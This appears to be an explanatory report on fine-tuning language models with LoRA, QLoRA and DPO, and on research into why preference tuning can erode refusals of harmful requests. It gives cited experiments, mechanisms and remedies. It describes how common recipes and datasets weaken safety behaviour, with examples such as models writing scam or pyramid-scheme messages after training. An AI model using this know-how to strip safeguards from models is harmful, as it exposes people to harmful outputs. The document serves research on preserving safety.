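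### LoRA: training a small correction

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of parameters. In full fine-tuning, the program can change every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrices and learns a correction to each one that the developer selects:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, so B and A together contain fewer parameters, r × (d + k), than W, which contains d × k. The setting α controls the size of the correction.

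In Mistral 7B, for example, many of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so each has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the correction to one of them has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. If the developer applies LoRA to all seven large matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, the adapter has about 42 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter takes up 84 megabytes and the full model about 14 gigabytes.

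Training a small number of parameters can still change every entry of W, because the product of B and A is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The low rank limits only the pattern of these changes.

Most adapters on Hugging Face use LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues found it in 48,007 of the 49,982 configuration files, most often with a rank of 4 and an α of 16. At rank 4, the Mistral adapter would have about 10 million parameters. Many of the adapters are for tasks such as sorting tweets, so these settings may not be typical of chat models.

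### QLoRA and the memory calculation

The main benefit of LoRA is lower memory use. Training with AdamW, the usual optimiser, commonly takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, and briefly converting them back to higher precision for calculations, while keeping the adapter at higher precision throughout.

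The second column of the table shows the result of this arithmetic for a seven-billion-parameter model with a 42-million-parameter adapter. The other columns give estimates from LLaMA Factory, an open-source training program.

| Method | Calculation, 7 billion parameters | Published estimate, 7 billion | Published estimate, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 × 16 = 112 GB | 120 GB | 1,200 GB |
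| LoRA, 16-bit | 14 + 0.7 = 14.7 GB | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 3.5 + 0.7 = 4.2 GB | 6 GB | 48 GB |

The calculation leaves out the intermediate values that the program stores while processing text, which take up more memory as the examples get longer. The published estimates are also for fine-tuning in general, and DPO needs more memory than SFT because each step processes two answers.

Full fine-tuning of a small model takes two 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs, while QLoRA can run on a gaming GPU. LLaMA Factory offers a notebook for tuning Llama 3 on a free cloud GPU. Since March 2024, it has also supported QLoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model with two 24-gigabyte GPUs.

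### Memory for the reference model

DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities. ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face, described the straightforward approach in its *LLM Human Alignment Training Documentation*. The program loads both the reference model and the model being trained, which requires at least two GPUs if each has 24 gigabytes of memory or less.

With LoRA, DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model. The frozen model underneath the adapter is the reference model, so the program can switch the adapter off to compute the reference probabilities, then switch it back on. Ludwig, another training tool, advertises that ORPO saves roughly half the memory of DPO. That is plausible if the DPO program loads the frozen model twice, but much less plausible if it switches the adapter off instead.

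Switching the adapter off gives DPO the wrong reference model if the developer also used LoRA for SFT and continues training the same adapter, because this restores the model from before SFT. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide gives three remedies. The developer can load two complete models, which wastes memory. Merging the SFT adapter into the model and training a new adapter on top is more efficient, but after QLoRA the developer must first convert the 4-bit model back to higher precision, which makes the merged model large again. The third option is to load the SFT adapter twice under different names and train only one copy, which adds little more to memory use than the size of the adapter.

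### What the software does and checks

The central program is TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a free library from Hugging Face. The August 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide opens with a few lines of Python that train Qwen3 0.6B on UltraFeedback. They specify only the model and dataset, leaving the other settings at their defaults, which include β = 0.1, a learning rate of one millionth, three passes over the data, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per example. Adding an argument turns on LoRA, for which Hugging Face recommends a learning rate about ten times higher. Users can also choose among 15 losses, including IPO and a length-normalised version of DPO. In an older edition, Hugging Face reported that a similar run with a half-billion-parameter model took about three minutes on eight graphics cards.

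During training, TRL records the loss, the margin between chosen and rejected answers, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and the log-probability of each kind of answer. These metrics describe the model's behaviour on preference data and do not measure whether it refuses harmful requests. By default, TRL does not test the model on held-out pairs. A developer can add a custom measure, but has to supply the prompts and the scoring.

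According to the older guide, a rising margin shows that the model is producing better responses. But the margin can also rise while the chosen answers become less likely, as in the earlier worked example. In the newer edition, Hugging Face explains that DPO typically works more by suppressing rejected answers than by promoting chosen ones. Following either edition's advice would not show a developer that their model had stopped refusing.

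The Alignment Handbook, also from Hugging Face, provides complete recipes for training models with TRL. Each recipe is a configuration file with every setting for one training run, so other developers can repeat the run or change a single line. The project's description, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists scripts for continued pretraining, SFT, DPO and ORPO, each of which can train either the full model or an adapter. According to the project's release notes, the team added a recipe in February 2024 for Constitutional AI, a safety method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. This recipe is separate from the Zephyr recipe, so developers who follow only the Zephyr recipe do not run it.

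Unsloth can run the same training up to twice as fast with up to 70% less graphics memory, according to Hugging Face. The memory savings were smaller in the older guide's measurements for DPO on Zephyr 7B. On an A100, a data-centre card, Unsloth ran 1.88 times as fast as the standard program and used 11.6% less memory. On a T4, a much weaker card, it ran 1.55 times as fast and used 18.6% less memory.

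Axolotl and LLaMA Factory spare the developer most of the programming. Axolotl configures the whole run from one file and relies on Hugging Face's libraries, including TRL, for much of the work. LLaMA Factory supports SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, each with full training, LoRA or QLoRA. A developer can control it from a web page without writing code, or use three commands at the command line to train an adapter, chat with the result and merge the adapter into the model. AMD estimates that its tutorial on fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with LLaMA Factory takes about an hour.

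Some of these tools include tests of ability. In 2023, LLaMA Factory's developers added MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, which are sets of exam-style questions in English and Chinese. After preference tuning, a model can score as well on these tests as it did before while refusing far fewer harmful requests.

### Zephyr-7B

Zephyr-7B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1 and three passes over the data, the same choices as in TRL's example and defaults. It became the standard demonstration that a small team could build a good chat model with DPO and no human annotators.

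Tunstall and colleagues chose Mistral 7B because they considered it the best base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated on 30 topics. The model they first trained on the whole dataset made capitalisation mistakes and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and applied filters that favoured helpfulness and removed unwanted responses, leaving about 200,000 conversations.

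In the *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, the description published with the model, the Hugging Face team reports that removing the "in-built alignment" of the datasets raised the model's score on MT-Bench and made it more helpful, but that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it. The paper describes filters only for UltraChat, and neither document lists the phrases the filters matched, so it is unclear how many of the removed answers were refusals of harmful requests and how many were pointless disclaimers like the one about cleaning a car.

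MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas such as writing, reasoning and coding, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The questions are ordinary tasks, so being able to refuse doesn't help a model's score, and unnecessary refusals lower it. A team that tunes its data to raise this score therefore has a reason to remove refusals.

For DPO, the team used UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. They used the answer with the highest average score from GPT-4 as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the worst answer to add variety and make the task harder. They trained all the parameters, without LoRA, and made one pass over the SFT data and three over the preference pairs.

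Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $64 to $128. This excludes failed attempts and the cost of the data, which other researchers had already paid for. GPT-4 rated about 256,000 answers to produce UltraFeedback, and anyone can now download the ratings for free.

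The resulting model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a lab-aligned model ten times the size. On AlpacaEval, a test of 805 mostly ordinary requests, it beat a fixed older model 90.6% of the time, while Llama 2 Chat did so 92.7% of the time. Tunstall and colleagues caution that GPT-4, the judge on both tests, tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own outputs.

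They also tested which stages were necessary. After SFT alone the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and one pass of DPO raised this to 7.00. A second round of SFT, on the best UltraFeedback answers, lowered the score to 6.19, so the gain from DPO did not come simply from training on good answers. DPO without SFT scored only 4.76. That model had not learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.

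The training log on the model card clearly shows likelihood displacement. On held-out pairs, the average log-probability fell by about 45 for the chosen answers and about 83 for the rejected ones over the run. The loss on these pairs dropped from 0.693 to about 0.50 early in the first pass, then climbed to 0.75, above its starting value. The model still ranked 78% of the pairs correctly, but it had very high confidence in some of its wrong rankings. Most developers would read this as overfitting and stop sooner. The Zephyr team also noticed the overfitting but continued because the chat scores kept improving.

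The team left safety for later work, partly because synthetic safety data is harder to curate. In an example in their paper's appendix, the model wrote a scam text message on request both before and after DPO, though the later version added a note that the message was for educational purposes. The team thought the model would probably be safer if the DPO data included prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Applying the same recipe to a lab-aligned model, as TRL's short example does, could also make that model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

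### Safety content in the common datasets

GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on harmlessness. A harmful answer could therefore outscore a refusal. If a prompt asks for a phishing email, for example, a refusal might score 1, 5, 5 and 2 on those qualities, on a scale of 1 to 5, for an average of 3.25. A competent phishing email might score 5, 4, 4 and 5, for an average of 4.5, and become the chosen answer. These scores are invented, and in practice GPT-4 might mark the email down. Experiments are needed to measure how much such pairs change refusals.

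Many of the pairs also show only a weak preference. Because the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three, about a third of pairs compare the best answer with the second best. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, trained a Mistral model with SimPO on this data and found that the model's reward margins clustered around zero. They treat pairs with margins near zero as ambiguous. These margins come from the model, not from human ratings, so some may reflect the model's failure to learn a real difference.

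A model card that mentions UltraFeedback may refer only to its prompts. Sun and colleagues, following Meng and colleagues, used the model they were about to tune to generate five new answers to each prompt. A separate reward model then scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. The safety content of these pairs therefore depends on how the original model responds and how the reward model scores its responses. If a lab-aligned model refuses a harmful prompt in all five answers, the pair compares two refusals. If it refuses in four and complies in one, the chosen answer may be either a refusal or the compliant answer.

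Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from 2022, deliberately includes harmful requests. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's models. In most conversations they asked for help, and the more helpful reply became the chosen one. In roughly a quarter they tried to provoke harmful replies, and the less harmful reply became the chosen one. Because that reply only had to be less harmful than the other, it may be an awkward refusal or even a somewhat harmful answer.

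PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, labels which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is safer. It also labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Standard DPO uses only one preference per pair, so the developer has to choose either the helpfulness or the safety preference. A developer who chooses helpfulness could train a model to give fuller answers to harmful requests, despite using a dataset with "Safe" in its name.

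Orca-style pairs are made without comparing the answers. In Intel's version, which has about 13,000 pairs, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote every chosen answer and Llama 2 13B Chat wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger models do better. The prompts are mostly reasoning and language exercises, so few invite a refusal. But Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat to be cautious, and when it declined a prompt that the GPT model answered, its refusal became the rejected answer. Before training, a developer can find such pairs by searching the rejected column for phrases like "I cannot".

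### Merging, quantising and uploading

After training with LoRA, the developer can upload the adapter by itself or merge it into the original model first. Merging an adapter means computing W + (α/r) × B × A once and saving the result as an ordinary model. (The term "model merging" usually refers instead to combining the parameters of two or more trained models.) A separate adapter only works with the model it modifies, so a tester knows the parent model and can compare its behaviour with and without the adapter. A merged model runs by itself, and a tester may have to rely on the uploader to say which model it came from.

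The tuned model is usually quantised next, often by someone else. On Hugging Face, *zephyr 7b beta GGUF* offers a third party's compressed copies of Zephyr for programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on personal computers. The uploader states that the copies keep 97–99% of the original's quality, but tells readers in the MMLU Pro entry to run that benchmark themselves. Even a measured score would not show whether the compressed model refuses the same requests as the original.

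Many people download these copies. Longpre and colleagues traced 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to a single repackaging group, lmstudio-community. The Zephyr team put its warning about problematic text on the original model card, so people who download a copy see it only if the repackager reproduced it.

TRL can upload a finished model and draft its model card automatically. The drafted part of Zephyr's card lists the learning rate, batch size, random seed and DPO measurements every 100 steps. The team had to write the paragraph about safety themselves, and Hugging Face does not require uploaders to include one.

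## Theory: why preference tuning can reduce refusals

Preference tuning can lower a model's refusal rate even when the developer is trying to raise it. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which apply to different kinds of data. Likelihood displacement can make a model refuse less even if the data marks refusals as the chosen answers. Forgetting could weaken refusals when the data contains no harmful requests. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, almost any further training could disturb it. If a model learns unequally from chosen and rejected answers, it could end up less safe than its safety data should have made it. More than one explanation may apply to the same training run.

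### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers across a dataset while training lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

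They found both kinds in a very small experiment. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with one word to show whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the chosen words. Then they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words, and repeated this ten times with different prompts.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of other words, including "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

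The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was temporary. After five training steps, its probability had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25 it was no longer among the three words that had gained most, and by step 100 nearly all the gains went to variants of "no". The harm from displacement can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between training examples or to the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues observed it when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on one example, and in base models that had not gone through SFT. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can occur without them.

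### Why similar answers cause displacement

To choose its next token, a model compares two vectors for each token z in its vocabulary. The hidden embedding h represents the text so far, and the unembedding W(z) represents the token. The token's score is their inner product ⟨W(z), h⟩, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

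For a pair of one-token answers, DPO moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected). This raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction, which may not include the chosen token. Suppose token vectors have only two coordinates, the first of which roughly measures agreement. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is (−1, 1) − (−3, 0) = (2, 1). The table shows the effect of moving h by half that difference.

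| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 60% | 23% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3.0 | 30% | 1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +2.5 | 10% | 76% |

Tuning the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "No" 24 times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, so the loss improved. But the model now usually answers "Yes". "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

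The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which push the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues include them in their theorem for one-token answers. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster when the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors have a larger inner product, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more with the difference between those two vectors. In all six combinations of model and word pair that they measured, most of this difference was perpendicular to the chosen token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16.

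Ren and Sutherland suggested a rival account in 2024, in which pushing down a rejected token "squeezes" probability into tokens that were already likely. They studied a simplified model in which h stays fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never becomes less likely in that setting, because the upward push on it offsets the squeeze. A full explanation therefore has to include how h changes.

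### The CHES score

An answer of many tokens has a hidden embedding at each position. Let S⁺ be the sum of these embeddings for the chosen answer, and S⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The embeddings come from the model the developer is about to train, so the same pair can have a high score for one model and a low score for another.

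The formula simplifies the underlying theorem, which gives each combination of token positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers set all the coefficients to one after finding that most were positive in the models and datasets they examined. They also treat every hidden embedding as freely adjustable during training, although in a real network the same parameters produce all of them. The theorem describes the direction of change at one instant and does not predict where a long training run will end.

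The score still predicted displacement well in practice. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The probability of the chosen answers fell more for groups with higher scores, and it rose for the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

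CHES partly measures length. Almost all pairs of hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer raises the score. One high-scoring pair consists of two tutorials on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the chosen answer and 564 in the rejected one. To remove this bias, the researchers define a length-normalised version that uses the average embedding of each answer instead of the sum.

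Later research still links displacement to similarity. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats displacement as a critical problem for DPO and its variants, and relates it to pairs whose answers are similar by model-dependent measures.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could affect safety. They had two lab-aligned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each generate two answers to each unsafe prompt from *SORRY-Bench*. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

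Because the models already refused most of the prompts, both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (refusal erosion of 41.0 points) and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT (25.7 points). The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both of its original answers but wrote the email after training.

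All the prompts were unsafe, and whenever only one answer in a pair was a refusal, it was labelled as the preferred one. Because there was no competing pressure to be helpful, the result is good evidence that displacement can harm safety. Few community developers train only on unsafe prompts, but those who build UltraFeedback pairs from their own model's answers can also end up comparing two refusals.

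The comparison covered three remedies: adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss, using human-labelled "gold" answers that various models gave to the same prompts, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large fall |
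| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no fall |
| DPO on gold answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | no fall |
| DPO on lowest-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rise, larger than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusals the most, yet the chosen answers still became much less likely. Where the lost probability goes therefore matters more than how much is lost. Pairs with low scores mostly contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. If DPO makes the compliant answer less likely, the probability may well go to other wordings of a refusal. The model would then refuse more often, even though the exact refusal in the data has become less likely.

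Filtering discards most of the data, so a developer with few pairs might prefer the SFT term. If the researchers used each of the 440 *SORRY-Bench* instructions once, the 5% filter left only about 19 pairs for training. Refusal rates fell again when they kept more than 15% of the pairs. They did not test whether CHES filtering also improves models trained on general instructions.

Displacement is often harmless outside this experiment. The log-probability of Zephyr's chosen answers fell by about 45, close to the 48 in the Llama experiment, while its chat scores improved. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an UltraFeedback answer and so loses more per token. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Suan*, where they trained models on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO markedly lowered the likelihood of the chosen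 answers but greatly improved resistance to harmful requests. It also lowered answer quality and increased over-refusal, which is the opposite of the problem in the *SORRY-Bench* experiment.

These cases look the same in a training log that records only the log-probability of the chosen answers. Shi and colleagues propose two further warning signs, based on the ten most likely next tokens at each position. One is that the probabilities among those ten become more uneven after first evening out, which suggests that other tokens are overtaking those in the chosen answer. The other is that the combined probability of the ten tokens falls, which makes the output more random. Both signs predicted a decline in general answer quality in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

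### Forgetting when the data contains no harmful requests

General-purpose preference data contains few refusals, so displacement between two refusals cannot explain much of its effect on safety. The usual alternative explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages an older skill. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses this term for the loss of safety behaviour during SFT on harmless data.

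Training on one prompt can affect another because all prompts share the same token vectors. Suppose a developer trains on a pair for prompt A, with one-token answers a⁺ (chosen) and a⁻ (rejected). According to an equation that Razin and colleagues derive, the log-probability of an answer y to prompt B changes in proportion to

⟨h(A), h(B)⟩ × (c + π(a⁻|B) − π(a⁺|B))

where c is 1 if y is the chosen token, −1 if it is the rejected token and 0 otherwise. They state the result for prompts in the dataset, but the same calculation works for a prompt outside it, such as a harmful request.

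For example, suppose A is a harmless question that some model needlessly refused, so the chosen answer begins with "Sure" and the rejected one with "Sorry". Orca-style datasets can contain such pairs. Suppose B is a harmful request to which the model in training replies "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. The bracket is −1 + 0.90 − 0.05 = −0.15 for "Sorry" and 1 + 0.90 − 0.05 = 1.85 for "Sure". If the embeddings of the two prompts point in similar directions, training on A makes the model more likely to comply with B. If they are at right angles, training on A doesn't affect B in this way. In a real network, training on A also changes h(B), which the equation ignores.

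A stronger version of the forgetting explanation is that the model loses its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used SFT on five harmless datasets to produce 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for counting refusal as weakened.

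The type of data made a large difference. LoRA tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the mathematics data raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only a model's internal vectors, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the separation between the two classes was 97% to 113% of its original size in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. On requests from other test sets, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of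 84% of the original separation.

After SFT on harmless data, the models were less likely to refuse requests that they still represented as harmful, which is strong evidence against the idea that such training erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. However, a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues also did not test preference tuning. DPO might act in the same way, but establishing that would require the same measurements on models before and after DPO.

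If forgetting is the cause, mixing some refusals of harmful requests into the training data should help. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that, in SFT, a model trained on too many safety examples began to reject harmless requests as well.

### Safety training that reaches only the first tokens

Using probes, Cao and colleagues found a large change just before the answer begins. A chat model's input ends with formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first token of its answer from the last of these. At that position, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. It shrank more in versions whose harmful compliance had risen more. The researchers do not claim that this change causes the loss of refusals.

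The drop in refusals after preference tuning fits an earlier account of safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" made base models much safer too, reducing the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

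Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned models' token predictions on harmful answers with those of their base versions. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later. A small change at the start can therefore decide the whole answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with a compliant phrase 5% of the time. If training shifts the log-odds by 3 towards compliance, the refusal rate drops to 49%, even if the model's predictions for later tokens, given the preceding text, stay the same.

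Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training would concentrate on the opening of a response. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict most of the rest, and training has little effect on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If a token has probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for a token at 50% but only 0.01 for one at 99%.

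The theorem covers SFT and DPO when training starts from a base model. It assumes that after some position the model gives every next token in the answer a probability above 1 − ε. The effect of training on the tokens after that position is then at most proportional to √(2ε). If the training steps are small enough, the model's predictions for those tokens stay close to the base model's.

Real models satisfy this assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B became more confident after the first few tokens, but only to probabilities of around 0.5. At that probability √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound hardly restricts anything. The measurements support the general idea better than they support the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the same concentration, which is that early tokens receive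 training signals from many parts of the loss because they influence every later prediction.

Shallow alignment may also have contributed to the *SORRY-Bench* result. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, so if both begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. In one of the Gemma pairs, both refusals begin "I cannot provide", so the loss for that pair does not directly train the model to keep that opening likely. Training on the words that follow can still make the opening less likely, because the model uses the same parameters to predict both.

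The explanation predicts that preference tuning removes refusals by changing how answers begin, and that the model could still complete a refusal if it started one. So far, the fine-tuning evidence comes mainly from SFT. Qi and colleagues found that SFT on harmful examples changed the first tokens most, and Cao and colleagues' results with harmless data point the same way. Researchers could test the prediction for DPO by measuring the probability of refusal openings before and after training on a general dataset such as UltraFeedback.

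### Unequal learning of chosen and rejected answers

DPO gives equal weight to raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, but a model may respond more to one than the other. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier analysis which found that DPO tends to concentrate on lowering the probability of rejected answers and depends heavily on the SFT model it starts from. If so, a model could learn to avoid the particular harmful answers in its data without learning much about how to refuse.

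Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the problem to how well the model already "comprehends" each answer. They measure this by how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer's tokens:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

Here H(y) is the average uncertainty per token without the prompt, and H(y|x) is the average with it. The paper calls I the mutual information, although it is only an estimate of what that term normally means. In 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the two answers often had quite different values of I. For unsafe prompts, the chosen, safe answer tended to have the higher value, perhaps because cautious replies are more predictable than harmful ones.

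The explanation predicts that training on pairs with a large gap will make a model less safe. To test this, Zhao and colleagues split the data at the median gap and trained Mistral 7B Instruct on each half with ordinary DPO. The model trained on the large-gap half reached larger margins between chosen and rejected answers, but the one trained on the small-gap half was safer. It scored 1.28 points higher on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe part of XSTest. The XSTest difference amounts to only eight of 200 prompts, so the evidence for the prediction is modest. Pairs with a large gap may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as length or topic.

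The proposed remedy, balanced DPO (B-DPO), gives less weight to the answer with the higher value of I. At the recommended setting, if I is 2 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one, their weights are about 0.52 and 1.48, while ordinary DPO gives both a weight of 1. A separate scaling factor keeps the overall size of the training steps close to that of ordinary DPO.

Qwen2 7B Instruct handled 80.5% of StrongReject requests safely before training, 84.0% after ordinary DPO and 92.0% after B-DPO. The figures for Mistral 7B Instruct were 47.1%, 70.3% and 73.5%. Ordinary DPO improved both models' safety on this test. Unequal learning would explain why the gains were not larger, but not why general preference data might reduce refusals.

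It is also uncertain how much of B-DPO's advantage comes from correcting the imbalance. Adding only the new weights to ordinary DPO raised Qwen's score from 84.0% to 85.3%. Adding only the scaling factor, which does not rebalance the two answers, raised it to 86.6%. Most of the gain appeared only with both changes, so better control of the training steps may account for part of it.

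## Experiments with general-purpose preference data

In the most detailed experiment with ordinary helpfulness data, DPO lowered a one-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate from about 90% to 57%. In experiments with larger models, results have ranged from no change in safety to a large drop. Differences in the dataset and starting model seem to explain much of this variation, though the researchers also measured safety in different ways.

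### Refusal erosion in OLMo-2-1B

Lu and colleagues started with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, saved early in pretraining after 49 billion tokens. They made six branches by continuing pretraining for 500 million tokens on six different kinds of text. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included refusals, and one pass of DPO over 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1. They repeated SFT, DPO and testing with three random seeds.

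The main comparison is between a branch that ended its pretraining on educational web pages and one that ended on safety text. After SFT, the educational branch refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety branch refused 88.2%. The team also ran SFT directly on a copy of the checkpoint, without the extra 500 million tokens, and that model refused 87.6%. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate then fell after DPO. BeaverTails is a collection of harmful prompts, and the team removed any that also appeared in the safety text.

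| Test prompts | No extra pretraining | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After DPO, the model without extra pretraining refused about 50% of the prompts, the web-text branch 57% and the safety-text branch 64%. Refusals fell least on AdvBench, where most requests are blunt. They fell much more on XSTest, possibly because its unsafe prompts are worded much like harmless questions.

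DPO changed the models very little in other respects. It moved the parameters in each layer by about 0.17% of their original size. Afterwards, the web-text branch ranked 49% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. The model had lost more than a third of its refusals, apparently without learning much about which answers GPT-4 preferred.

### The effect of earlier pretraining

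The two main branches refused almost equally often before DPO, so a developer who tested them then could not have predicted which would lose more refusals. Safety text protected refusals only if it came last in training. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal rates by an average of 21 points in the branch that ended on safety text and 36 points in the branch that began with it.

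Refusal phrases alone did not give this protection. Another branch finished pretraining on writing about how AI systems should behave, which contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Its safety behaviour eroded about as much as that of the web-text branch. The researchers suggest that refusals grounded in the safety text's critiques of unsafe answers may be harder to remove, but their measurements inside the model did not identify a mechanism.

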